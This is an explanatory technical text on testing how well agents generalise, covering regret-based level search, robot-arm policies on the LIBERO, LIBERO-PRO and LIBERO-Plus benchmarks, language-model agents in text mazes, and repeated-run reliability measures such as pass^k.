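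The quality of the lower bound depends on the references. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that if the comparison policy also fails on a hard but solvable level, the estimated regret is zero and the search moves on to other levels. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) describes a similar problem with using the best return so far, which requires at least one successful run and is therefore least likely to work on the hardest levels. This problem caused the failure in keys and chests.

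Estimates can also be too high, because in a game with chance events the best return on record may be a lucky one that no policy could match on average. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) warns that such errors can draw a search towards levels where the agent does poorly because of randomness. A tester can check a suspicious level by running both policies on it several times. In small mazes, the tester can calculate the shortest path instead of estimating the best return.

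When a random test finds no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but a search that finds none gives no such bound because it may have covered the wrong layouts. A tester who wants both a bound and examples of the rare layouts needs to run both.

### Scoring by the worst level

A tester can also give up searching and simply report the worst result on a fixed set of environment seeds:

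$$\min_{1\le i\le n}V(\pi;\theta_i).$$

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on learning rewards from expert demonstrations, uses a regret version of this score, which is the largest shortfall from optimal performance over a set of held-out maze dynamics (the rules that determine where each move takes the agent). Because regret is measured against the best achievable performance, one unsolvable seed can't ruin the score.

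The minimum score depends heavily on the number of seeds. If a mouse fails on one maze in 1,000, a test on 100 random mazes will include a failure about 10% of the time, and a test on 1,000 will include one about 63% of the time. Two policies should therefore be tested on the same seeds, and a minimum score means little without the number of seeds.

Chance variation between episodes on the same level also lowers the minimum observed success rate. Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time on every level, and a tester runs it 10 times on each of 100 levels. There is a 72% chance that it succeeds six times or fewer on at least one level, even though all the levels are equally hard. Before treating the worst level as a real weakness, the tester should rerun the policy on that level with fresh episodes and use only the new results. The same applies to any level a search selected for its bad results.

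### Does an unlikely level matter?

Regret deals with unsolvable levels, but the search can still find solvable levels that the agent will never meet. An operator may not care that a controller fails on a connection whose speed changes in unrealistic ways. Hè and colleagues let the operator restrict the search, for instance by limiting how much data a connection loses or how fast its capacity can change. The result then depends on these limits, which exclude real failures if they are too strict and let in many artificial ones if they are too loose.

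Many of the failures that Hè and colleagues found came from the same few mistakes, such as sending small jobs to slow servers while fast ones were idle. The group wrote rules that override a controller in these risky situations, which reduced the performance gaps by 79–85% in the first round. The rules also improved performance in difficult conditions that other search methods had produced and that the group had not used to write the rules. A strange worst case can therefore expose a weakness that also matters in more ordinary conditions.

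Rare failures can also be serious. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles without one. The company should not deploy a car that crashes more than once every 100 million miles, but confirming the crash rate by random testing would take at least 100 million miles of driving.

Even a level that would never occur in normal play can help show which goal an agent is pursuing, as long as the agent still behaves competently in it. CoinRun players never meet an end wall they can walk through, but such a wall helped show whether the agent was aiming for it. The more unusual the layout, the more likely the agent is to fail because it can't make sense of what it sees. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked for this kind of failure by also scoring their agents on the proxy goal.

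## Moving objects on a robot's table: the LIBERO tests

Like the mouse that runs to the corner, a robot arm can reach for the spot where the salad dressing stood in training, even though the bottle is now at the other end of the table. Until late 2025, the most popular test for vision-language-action models (robot policies that follow written instructions) could not reveal this mistake, because its objects hardly moved between training and testing.

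### Fifty starts at the same table

LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects on a table. *LIBERO* (2023) introduced it for research on lifelong learning, in which a robot learns many tasks and carries knowledge from one to the next. The original software can generate an unlimited number of tasks, but developers of vision-language-action models usually report results on four fixed suites of ten tasks each. In the Object suite, the arm puts a named grocery item into a basket. In the Spatial suite, it has to pick out a bowl by its position, for example next to the cookie box. The Goal suite includes tasks such as pushing a plate to the front of the stove, and tasks in the Long suite have several steps.

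Each task comes with 50 human demonstrations, and the standard test gives a policy 50 attempts at each of those tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides a task into a written instruction, a visual background, a set of objects, a starting arrangement and a condition for success. Only the starting arrangement differs between training and test, and the differences are too small to see. The test levels are technically new, but a policy could do well by storing one sequence of movements per task, much as D'Oro and colleagues' script stored clicks and keystrokes.

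Leading models score close to 100% on LIBERO, which leaves little room to measure further improvement. *Quantile Head for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports an average of 99.3%. Pahk, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *HABILIS Brain 0*, report 99.55%, up from 95.20% before a final round of training on the outcomes of the policy's own attempts.

### Swapping objects and shifting them

In October 2025, two groups published versions of LIBERO that change one factor at a time. LIBERO-PRO changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the surroundings. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varies seven factors: the layout of the objects, the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background textures and the image noise. In the main tests, none of the policies had trained on the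 changed versions.

Models failed most severely on the LIBERO-PRO position test. OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and π0, a model from the company Physical Intelligence that solves 94% of the original tasks, both score zero in all four suites on the public leaderboard, which *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) reproduces. The company's later model, π0.5, scores 38% in the Goal suite, 20% in Spatial, 17% in Object and 8% in Long.

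Layout changes in LIBERO-Plus lowered success rates much less. Seven of the ten models that Fei and colleagues tested lost between 15 and 24 percentage points, and the other three lost between 40 and 61. The success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned with a different method, fell from 97.1% to 77.1%.

The two groups tested different sets of models, but this doesn't explain the contrast, which also appeared when Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, ran the same six models on both tests. The table gives success rates in per cent. The position results cover the Object, Goal and Spatial suites, and the layout results cover all four.

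| Model | Original LIBERO | LIBERO-PRO, positions changed | LIBERO-Plus, layout changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.8 | 9.4 | 72.6 |
| SmolVLA | 87.3 | 0.0 | 60.0 |
| TurboVLA | 97.7 | 5.8 | 73.2 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 11.2 | 74.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 76.9 |
| π0.5 | 96.7 | 31.7 | 85.8 |

The explanation is what each test moves. LIBERO-PRO swaps the positions of an object involved in the task and another object, so the target is some distance from its usual place and something else is there instead. LIBERO-Plus changes the layout in two ways. It either adds unfamiliar objects and leaves the target where it was, or shifts or turns the target while preserving its relations to other objects, so a bowl "next to the cookie box" stays next to the cookie box. An arm that heads for the usual place can still succeed in every task with added objects, and perhaps in many where the target moves.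 When Fei and colleagues scored the two changes separately, extra objects made little difference to five of the models, including π0, while moving the target reduced success considerably.

Task selection also affects LIBERO-Plus scores. Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 candidate tasks and dropped those that all or most of their baseline models solved, which left 10,030. This lowered OpenVLA-OFT's layout score from 77.1% to 74.2%. They kept tasks that none of four reference models could solve, and readers can't tell from a score whether such a task is very hard or impossible.

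In LIBERO-Plus, changing the camera viewpoint or the arm's starting pose lowered π0's success rate more than moving the objects did. π0 succeeded in 15.8% of tasks with a different viewpoint and 6.6% with a different starting pose. The objects hadn't moved when the starting pose changed, so memorised object positions can't fully explain the 6.6% result. The policy may also depend on starting its movement from the usual pose.

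Tests that change one factor at a time can miss the way changes combine. Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate with no change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one change each, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. If each change removes the same share of successes with or without the other, then

$$s_{11} = \frac{s_{10}\,s_{01}}{s_{00}}.$$

OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.1% on the original tasks, 77.1% with a changed layout and 59.7% with a changed camera, so this rule predicts 47% with both changes. Fei and colleagues tested this model on pairs of changes, with 2,000 trials per condition. The covariance they used to measure interaction was consistently negative, which means $s_{11}$ was consistently below the predicted value.

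### Removing the bottle and blanking the instruction

Zhou and colleagues tried more extreme changes on the task "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". When they removed the bottle, the arm still went to where the bottle usually stood and tried to grasp it. When they put the alphabet soup there instead, the arm grasped the soup. When they replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd", the arm still fetched the salad dressing. These are illustrated cases without success rates, so they don't show how often each failure happens.

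Fei and colleagues found that rewording the instruction lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by only 15.6 points, and they considered three explanations. The model might understand the new wording, pick out a few keywords, or not use the instruction at all. The keyword explanation seemed unlikely because some of the rewrites replaced object names with descriptions, such as "the flat surface used for holding food" for a plate, and did little harm. When the group gave the model a blank instruction, its success rate hardly changed in the Object suite and dropped by a large amount only in the Long suite.

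In another test, the instruction named a different object in the same scene, for example the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, and the condition for success was changed to match. The success rate fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to fetch the original object. So OpenVLA-OFT had seemed robust to changes in wording mostly because it ignored the instructions. Ignoring them has little effect on success in the original scenes, because the picture of the table is usually enough to identify the task.

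Not every model ignores its instruction. Zhang and colleagues recorded where the gripper first closed in five Object tasks, which distinguishes three kinds of policy:

| What the policy follows | Target moved, same instruction | Same scene, another object requested |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | Goes to the original task's usual place | Goes to the original task's usual place |
| A place remembered for the instruction | Goes to the original task's usual place | Goes to the requested object's place in its own training scenes |
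| The object it can see | Goes to the object | Goes to the object |

The second test can distinguish a policy that follows the scene from one that remembers a place for each instruction. In the first test, both go to the same spot. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to the place associated with the scene. The three π models responded to the new instruction, but π0 and π0-FAST went to where the requested object had stood in its own training scenes, and π0.5 usually did the same.

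A wording test can therefore favour the model that makes less use of its instruction. In LIBERO-Plus, rewording the instructions lowered π0's score by 33 points, about twice OpenVLA-OFT's drop, although π0 is the one that acts on its instruction.

Recording the first grasp also shows that a success rate of zero can have different causes. SmolVLA completed no tasks in either the Object or the Spatial suite after the position changes. In the Object suite it never closed its gripper on the requested object, while in the Spatial suite it did so in 88.8% of episodes.

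### Two routes from words to movement

When π0.5 returns to the old place, it may have failed to find the requested object, or it may have found the object and gone to the old place anyway. To investigate, Zhang and colleagues examined each model's *attention*, the weights that determine how much one part of the input influences the processing of another. Attention from an object's name followed the object to its new position in π0.5, but not in π0 or π0-FAST.

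High attention to information doesn't prove that it affects the movement, so the group also tested the two routes through which the instruction can influence π0.5's movements. In the first, the words change how the network processes the image, which helps it locate the named object. In the second, they act directly on the part that generates movements. The group blocked the network connections for one route at a time and ran 200 episodes with moved targets.

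A swap can put an object in a place that belongs to another training task, so an arm that reaches it there might still be going to a remembered place. The unmodified model reached the moved object in 42 of the 200 episodes, and excluding these ambiguous cases left 29. Blocking the route through the image reduced that count from 29 to 0, while blocking the direct route increased it to 64. In the original scenes, the model with the direct route blocked still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes.

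These results suggest that π0.5 can often locate the moved object and that this affects its movements, but the direct route usually directs the arm to the object's old position. In the original scenes, both routes direct the arm to the same place, so ordinary tests never showed the conflict.

The group then strengthened the first route and suppressed the second without retraining. This raised the share of Object episodes in which π0.5 reached the moved target from 22.0% to 52.6%, and its success rate from 16.6% to 40.8%. Since the weights hadn't changed, many of the original failures can't have been due to a lack of motor skill. The group chose the strength of the correction on 11 development tasks, using starting states that also appear in the evaluation, so the gain may be slightly overstated. The correction didn't help with the barbecue sauce, whose name attracted little attention to the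 right bottle. The model probably couldn't tell which object to fetch.

### Zeros inside a respectable total

Singh and Kanjilal examined LIBERO-PRO in detail when they tested their own policy, RageVLA. The benchmark summarises a model by its average over all suites and all five kinds of change. Two of these, the look of the objects and the wording, leave the layout and the task as they were, so a policy can do well on them by repeating what it did in training. Splitting the total gives a different picture:

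| Model | Total | Look of objects and wording | Positions and task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| π0 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| X-VLA | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| π0.5 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| RageVLA | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.55 |

OpenVLA's total is almost the same as π0.5's, although OpenVLA solved none of the tests with moved objects or new tasks. RageVLA has a much higher total but does worse than π0.5 when only the objects' appearance changes. RageVLA's training data varied the positions of objects but not their colours or textures.

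The column for new tasks has another problem. LIBERO stores each task in a text file, and LIBERO-PRO rewrites the instruction inside the file but leaves the file's name unchanged. The usual evaluation code reads the instruction from the file's name. With this code, a policy receives the original wording in the wording test, so that test measures nothing new. In the task test, the policy receives the old instruction while the program checks for the new goal, so a policy that followed its instruction exactly would fail.

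Singh and Kanjilal gave RageVLA the new instructions, but they could not determine which version each model on the leaderboard had received. They cite an independent evaluation, posted in an online discussion of the benchmark, in which π0.5 scored 4% on new tasks with instructions from the file names and 26% with the correct ones. Its leaderboard score is 1%. RageVLA scored 52% on new tasks, so with correct instructions it leads π0.5 by 26 points, about half the 51-point lead implied by the leaderboard score.

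Zhang and colleagues' measurements are also a reason to doubt the published zeros. On the three suites they tested, π0.5 succeeded in 29.6% of the new tasks and π0 in 24.7%, while the leaderboard lists both models at 1% or less in every suite. The π0.5 result is close to the 28% that the independent evaluation implies for the same three suites.

The wording column is less affected, at least for π0.5, which scored about 96% in the independent evaluation with either source of instructions. But a high published score on reworded instructions can mean that a model understood them, ignored them or never received them.

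### Success against distance

The position test on the leaderboard gives one score for each suite, regardless of how far the objects moved. LIBERO-PRO also includes a less familiar test for the Object suite that moves only the item to be picked up, by 7 to 35 cm along one of the table's two axes. Zhou and colleagues plotted some results against distance without explaining the units, and Singh and Kanjilal later worked out from the files that 0.1 units is 7 cm.

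RageVLA and the published π0.5 checkpoint both went through the same test program, with 20 starting states for each of the ten tasks at every distance. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Distance moved | RageVLA, x-axis | π0.5, x-axis | RageVLA, y-axis | π0.5, y-axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 cm | 98.0 | 91.0 | 99.5 | 92.0 |
| 14 cm | 88.0 | 59.5 | 94.0 | 61.0 |
| 21 cm | 90.5 | 39.5 | 83.5 | 18.5 |
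| 28 cm | 86.5 | 10.5 | 49.5 | 7.0 |
| 35 cm | 44.5 | 0.0 | 26.0 | 0.0 |

With nothing moved, π0.5 succeeded in every episode and RageVLA in 96.5%. After a 28 cm shift along the x-axis, π0.5 succeeded in 10.5% and RageVLA in 86.5%. With 200 episodes each, that difference is far too large to be due to chance.

The gradual decline also shows that π0.5 does more than replay memorised movements. A policy that only did that would miss an object 14 cm away, but π0.5 still succeeded in about 60% of those episodes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the arm first heads for a remembered place, and that the cameras then help it adjust to an object nearby. This fits their own distance test in the Goal suite, in which they moved the target and left its old place empty. π0.5's gripper first closed on the target in every episode when they had moved it less than 20 cm, but in only 24% when they had moved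 it more than 30 cm. Such local adjustment would also help with the milder shifts in LIBERO-Plus.

Some of the decline at the largest distances comes from faulty test files. At 35 cm along the x-axis, the item starts beyond the arm's reach in five of the ten tasks. Along the y-axis, the files make room for the item by moving other objects off the table. In one task at 28 cm and four at 35 cm, these objects include the basket that should receive the item. Another file at 35 cm doesn't load. Singh and Kanjilal count half of the 35 cm episodes on each axis as impossible, so a perfect policy would score 50%.

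They report the results with and without these episodes. Without them, RageVLA's success rate at 35 cm rises to 83% along the x-axis and 52% along the y-axis, while π0.5's stays at zero. The published rates are slightly inconsistent. RageVLA's 44.5% success rate over all 200 episodes means 89 successes, but its 83% rate over the 100 possible episodes means only 83. The other six successes must have come from episodes classed as impossible, so the limit chosen for the arm's reach was probably a little too strict.

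### Correct pictures, wrong positions

RageVLA's results don't show whether it acts on where the objects are or has stored so many movements that one of them usually fits, but its design allows a direct test. One part of the system converts the main camera image into a list of the objects and their positions. A second part generates the movements from this list and one summary each of the main image, the wrist camera's view and the instruction.

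Singh and Kanjilal gave each detected object the position and orientation of the next object on the list and changed nothing else. In the original layouts, success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. A policy that replayed stored movements would have done well there, because the table and the camera images had not changed. In layouts with swapped objects, success fell from 96.5% to 3%. The policy therefore does use the positions it receives. The remaining 21.5% in the original layouts may reflect some bias towards familiar places, but it could also depend on how the positions were exchanged.

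Removing the list had a very different effect. Success stayed at 96.5% in the original layouts but fell to 69% in swapped layouts. A tester who only removed the list in the original layouts might have concluded that the policy didn't use it. The other inputs can make up for a missing list, especially in a familiar scene, but they usually can't correct for a wrong one. Singh and Kanjilal occasionally left out each kind of input during training, which may help explain why the system works so well without the list.

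### Two systems that differ in everything

The comparison between RageVLA and π0.5 doesn't show which feature of RageVLA makes it more robust, because the two systems differ in both training data and design.

π0.5's training on LIBERO used the original demonstrations, in which each object was nearly always in the same place. Singh and Kanjilal rearranged the demonstrations for RageVLA by computer. They cut each one into phases, such as approaching an object or placing it, and moved the gripper's path along with the object. If $T_o$ is the object's original position and orientation, written as a matrix, $\tilde T_o$ its new one and $T_e$ the gripper's original one at some moment, the gripper's new position and orientation is

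$$\tilde T_e = \tilde T_o\,T_o^{-1}\,T_e.$$

The inverse $T_o^{-1}$ expresses the gripper's pose relative to the object, and $\tilde T_o$ places that relative pose at the object's new location. The researchers joined the phases with new connecting movements, ran each combined movement in the simulator and kept only those that completed the task. This produced 132,610 training demonstrations with objects almost anywhere within the arm's reach.

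An item moved by 28 cm is therefore out of distribution for π0.5, whereas RageVLA has trained on similar layouts, though not that exact one. RageVLA also has a separate system for locating objects, trained on exact positions from the simulator. Singh and Kanjilal did not measure how much the training data and the model's design each contributed. Training π0.5 on the rearranged demonstrations, and RageVLA on the original ones, would separate the two effects. The researchers also trained RageVLA with one seed and ran all their tests in simulation.

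An experiment by Fei and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of the data. They further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations with varied cameras, lighting, backgrounds, wording, image noise and extra objects. Success with a changed camera viewpoint rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Success with a changed starting pose for the arm, which the new demonstrations did not vary, rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The layout score rose from 68.7% to 77.6%, although the new demonstrations added objects without moving the targets. More varied data can clearly help without a new design, but this experiment doesn't show whether it would help with large displacements.

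### Scores at the end of 2026

The best learned policies have improved on the milder layout test. *ObjDream* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists π0.5 at 85.7% on LIBERO-Plus layouts, while the best model in Fei and colleagues' original list scored 74.2%. Swapped objects are still difficult. *Quantile Head for Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that SimVLA, a 2026 model, scores 98.6% on the original tasks but 8.3% on LIBERO-PRO's position test. RageVLA averages 59% on that test.

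General vision-language models can also control the arm step by step, but their success depends heavily on how much they reason. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026), a model trained only on LIBERO solved 21.9% of the original tasks at a low reasoning setting and 74.4% at a very high one. At the very high setting, 33% of its episodes in the Long suite ended because it reached its limit of 256,000 tokens (pieces of text or image). A test of such a model has to keep the reasoning setting fixed, because the effect of changing it could be mistaken for a difference in robustness.

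The highest scores on LIBERO-PRO come from agents that write a program for each task. *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model a set of functions for locating objects, planning movements and controlling the arm. The agent writes a program, runs it in the simulator, and uses a detailed record of what went wrong to repair the program. With Claude Opus 5.5, the programs succeeded in 99% of attempts, averaged over 80 LIBERO-PRO tasks with changed positions or goals. On Goal tasks with changed positions, success ranged from 15% with GPT-6 Luna to 99% with Opus 5.5, which cost about $18 per task.

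Since programs can solve nearly all of the tasks, the difficulty of the position test can't explain scores near zero. In one Goal task, for example, the robot has to push a plate to the stove, and the position change puts a bowl in front of the plate and a box in its path. The program that Opus 5.5 wrote pushes both out of the way first and succeeds in 84% of attempts. The comparison isn't exact, because Lu and colleagues generated their own starting layouts and the programs also receive depth measurements and outlines of the objects.

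The 99% and the learned policies' scores measure different kinds of generalisation. The agent debugs its program on up to 15 practice layouts that already include the change, and Lu and colleagues then test the finished program on 50 other layouts of the same kind. These are held-out levels for the program, but they are out of distribution for π0.5, which had practised only on the original arrangement.

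Lu and colleagues also ran a test without practice. An agent using the older Claude Opus 4.6 could draw on notes from 90 other LIBERO tasks, but had to write each new program without debugging it. On the Long suite, it succeeded in 23% of attempts with changed positions and 38% with changed tasks. The older model and the harder suite may account for part of the difference from 99%, so it is unclear how much the lack of practice lowered the success rate.

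### A carrot and a banana

Tests on physical robots rarely isolate one factor as cleanly as simulated tests can. Ma and colleagues trained π0.5 on real-robot demonstrations of four tasks, including pressing a button and sweeping a table. Its average success rate was 66% in familiar settings and 53% in unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar settings included new arrangements and new backgrounds, so the 13-point drop can't be attributed to arrangement alone.

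Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, controlled object placement more carefully. In one experiment, they taught a low-cost SO-101 arm to rotate a carrot by 90 degrees and to move a banana back by 5 cm. They placed both objects at random positions in the demonstrations, so a policy could not succeed by remembering one place for each object. They then swapped the actions between the objects, for example by asking the arm to rotate the banana.

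π0.5 and another model, OTTER, were almost perfect on the pairs they had seen, but both failed to transfer the skills to the other object. The group's own model, which receives the name of the skill and the name of the object separately, transferred them reliably. Varying the positions had removed one regularity from the demonstrations but left another. The arm had only ever rotated carrots and only ever moved bananas, so either half of an instruction was enough to determine the whole task.

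## Language-model agents in rearranged grids and repeated tasks

It is hard to say which levels are out of distribution for a large language model. Its training text includes mazes, game guides and software manuals in unknown numbers, so a tester can't check it the way they could go through a robot's demonstrations and see that it only ever rotated carrots. The model also gets its goal from a written instruction instead of learning it from rewards in the test environment. However, a tester can still change one thing at a time and compare the results.

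### A maze written as text

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on square mazes printed as text. Each square was shown as one symbol for a wall, an open space, the goal or the agent. The model saw the whole grid and was told to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, choosing one move at a time. The group used five grid sizes, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, and six wall densities, from fully open to a maze without loops. They generated ten grids for each combination of size and density and ran the model ten times on each grid.

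When the whole grid is visible, a search algorithm can find the best moves from any square, so the group could score every move as optimal or not. The share of optimal moves fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% on open grids to 67% in mazes without loops. Part of the second drop comes from the scoring. On an open grid, two of the four directions usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so random moves would often be optimal. In a maze without loops, only one direction is right, so random moves would be optimal 25% of the time.

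Arghal and colleagues also tried a version that hid each square until the agent came near it. GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls and known dead ends, and even GPT-5.1 Thinking, a frontier model at the time, backtracked needlessly. The researchers dropped this version because they could not tell whether the agents were unable to reach the goal or were not pursuing it.

### Four changes that preserve the difficulty

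To rule out greater difficulty as the cause of a lower score, Arghal and colleagues used four changes that keep the grid's size, its wall density and the length of the shortest path:

- *Reflection* replaces the grid with its mirror image.
- *Rotation* turns it by 90 degrees.
- *Transposition* exchanges rows and columns.
- *Swapping start and goal* makes the agent travel the same route in reverse.

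These changes could still affect a language model. A quarter turn swaps the grid's rows and columns, so neighbouring squares that were next to each other in the text end up a whole line apart, and vice versa.

The group compared 300 grids with their altered versions and found no significant difference in success or in the share of optimal moves, with p-values from 0.18 to 0.95. As with Keshari's Heist scores, this does not establish equivalence, which would have required a margin chosen in advance. The group reports effect sizes, all 0.11 or less, but these are on a standardised scale, so readers can't tell how large a difference in percentage points the data rule out.

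The comparison can also miss a left-right bias, however many grids are tested. Suppose the model makes 90% optimal moves when the goal is to its right and 70% when the goal is to its left. Reflection swaps these rates, so if the generator puts the goal on each side equally often, the gains and losses cancel. The group's Wilcoxon signed-rank test detects only differences that tend to go in one direction, so it would miss this bias. A tester could find it by scoring goals on the left and right separately. Another way is to measure the typical size of the difference between a grid and its mirror image, ignoring its sign, and compare that with the typical size of the difference between two batches of runs on the same grid.

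### A key with nothing to unlock

Arghal and colleagues then added a key to the grid. In one version, the agent needs the key to open a locked door that blocks the way to the goal. In another, there is no door, so the key is useless. A third has two equally short paths to the goal with a useless key on one of them, and the group paired each of these grids with a copy that has no key.

| Grid | Reached the goal | Optimal moves | Picked up the key |
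|---|---|---|---|
| Key and locked door | 100% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Key, no door | 98.9% | 97.2% | 17.0% |
| Two paths, key on one | 71.4% | 76.0% | 67.3% |
| Two paths, no key | 75.5% | 74.3% | no key |

On the grids without a door, 75% of the non-optimal moves went towards the key. Only about 3% of all moves were non-optimal, so these were roughly 2 moves in 100. Some non-optimal moves would go towards the key by chance, and the group doesn't estimate how many.

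The 67.3% is also hard to interpret without a baseline, because a model that ignores the key may still favour one of two equal paths, for example by moving right before moving down. The copies without a key could provide that baseline, as the invisible coin did in CoinRun, if a tester counted how often the model crosses the square where the key would have been. Arghal and colleagues do not report this count. With about 100 pairs of runs, the drop in success from 75.5% to 71.4% is too small to be much evidence of a real difference.

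If the model does favour keys, a proxy goal is one of at least three possible explanations. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, the agent had such a goal and went out of its way to collect keys it could not use. But GPT-OSS-20B left the useless key alone in 83% of runs and nearly always reached the goal. On the grids with two paths, taking the key adds no steps, so a preference for it there doesn't show that the model would give up anything to get it.

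Arghal and colleagues suggest a second explanation, that the model associates keys with progress in games and doesn't always suppress this association in favour of the goal in the prompt. The key would then occasionally draw the model off its route.

The third explanation is the prompt, which describes the key as something that "can unlock doors" and includes the emphasised warning "You must pick up the key before you can open the door." The prompt's next sentence says this matters only if a door blocks the path, but a model could take the warning as an order. The group also ran the model at its low reasoning setting, because it would otherwise fail to finish reasoning within 10,000 tokens on large, dense grids.

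A tester could separate these explanations by changing the prompt and the length of the detour needed to reach the key. If the model stops collecting keys once the paragraph about doors is removed, the prompt caused the behaviour. If it still collects them but stops when the same symbol stands for a "grey tile", the word "key" matters. A proxy goal would become more plausible if the model kept making long detours to the key after reading that the grid has no doors.

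### Reading the model's own map

A model may also take a wrong step because its internal representation of the grid is wrong. To investigate this, Arghal and colleagues trained a *probe*, a small separate network that takes some of the model's internal activity and a square's coordinates, and predicts what is in that square. Applying the probe to every square produces a map of the grid as the model appears to represent it.

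The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly from activity in a middle layer just before the model started to reason. Its best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two steps off, but it often missed walls. The group also worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. They conclude that many of the model's failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness, which they could not have inferred from scores alone.

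The evidence is weaker than the 58% makes it sound. The published percentages imply the following breakdown of every 100 moves:

| Move is right on | 7 × 7 grids | 15 × 15 grids |
|---|---|---|
| Both grids | 89 | 66 |
| Decoded map only | 1 | 13 |
| Real grid only | 9 | 13 |
| Neither | 1 | 8 |

If the model acted on the decoded map, few of its moves should be right on the real grid but wrong on the decoded map. On the largest grids, such moves are as common as the mistakes that the decoded map explains, and on the smallest grids they are far more common. The model apparently has better information about the grid than the probe recovers, so some errors in the decoded maps come from the probe.

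Arghal and colleagues recognise that choosing a single position for the agent and the goal discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed several likely positions, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did. But with more positions, any move is also more likely to be right for at least one of them. Running the same analysis with blurred maps would show how many mistakes a wrong map can explain by chance.

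A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. The group tested for this by moving the agent or the goal in a grid, then copying the model's activity on the changed grid into a run on the original. Copying one layer at a time never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, but copying all layers at once did. By contrast, Mini and colleagues could often redirect their much smaller maze network by replacing 11 channels in one layer.

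The timing of the measurement also matters. After the model reasoned, the accuracy of the decoded maps fell from 75% to 60%. Another probe, which predicted the model's upcoming moves, improved from 41.5% to 66.5% accuracy on the next move (guessing would give 25%). A tester who measured only after the reasoning might wrongly conclude that the model never had a good map.

### At least once and every time

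Like the average preferences of Brown and Young's agents, the 17% for the useless key may hide large differences between grids. Success rates for agents that work on websites, in office software or at a command line may hide large differences too. A company that runs an agent all day cares whether it keeps handling refund requests successfully, while each customer cares about their own request.

If an agent solves a task with probability $p$ and its runs are independent, it succeeds at least once in $k$ runs with probability $1-(1-p)^k$ and in all $k$ runs with probability $p^k$. The first probability applies to the script, which needed only one success to copy.

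If an agent succeeds on each run with probability $p = 0.9$ and the runs are independent, it is almost certain to succeed at least once in $k = 8$ runs (pass@k), but the probability that it succeeds in all eight (pass^k) is only 43%. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) cautions that repeated runs are often not independent, so the formula $p^k$ for pass^k may not hold exactly.

The formula applies to one task. An average of 90% over many tasks could mean that the agent solves each of them 90% of the time, which gives 43% for eight runs in a row. It could also mean that the agent always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth, which gives 90%. As long as the runs on each task are independent, the average to the power $k$ is the lowest possible value:

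$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\,k} \;\ge\; \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)^{k}.$$

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an older result in which GPT-4o solved 61% of retail tasks in a single run of τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, but only 25% in every one of eight runs. If it had had the same 61% chance on every task in each run, it would have solved about 2% all eight times, so some tasks must have been much easier for it than others.

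To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task $n$ times, counts the successes $c$, calculates $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$ and averages over tasks. For 8 successes in 10 runs, the estimated chance of three successes in a row is 56/120, or 47%. Cubing the observed success rate is simpler and gives $0.8^3$, or 51%, but this method overestimates on average.

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. Each task starts from the same state in every run. The agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once and about 36% every time, so it solved about 42% in some runs but not others.

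Consistency has to be read alongside success rate, since an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an agent's consistency on a task is $(2\hat p-1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is its observed success rate. The least accurate of the 15 agents solves 17% of tasks but is more consistent than ten of the others.

### Five runs at the command line

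*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) examined newer models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks. The study used public leaderboard submissions with five runs per task, treated the earliest run as the recorded result and checked whether the other runs agreed with it. The last column is calculated from the study's counts and excludes runs that failed because of the test infrastructure.

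| Model | Tasks passed in the recorded run | Tasks passed in every run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 | 34 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 22 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34 | 22 |
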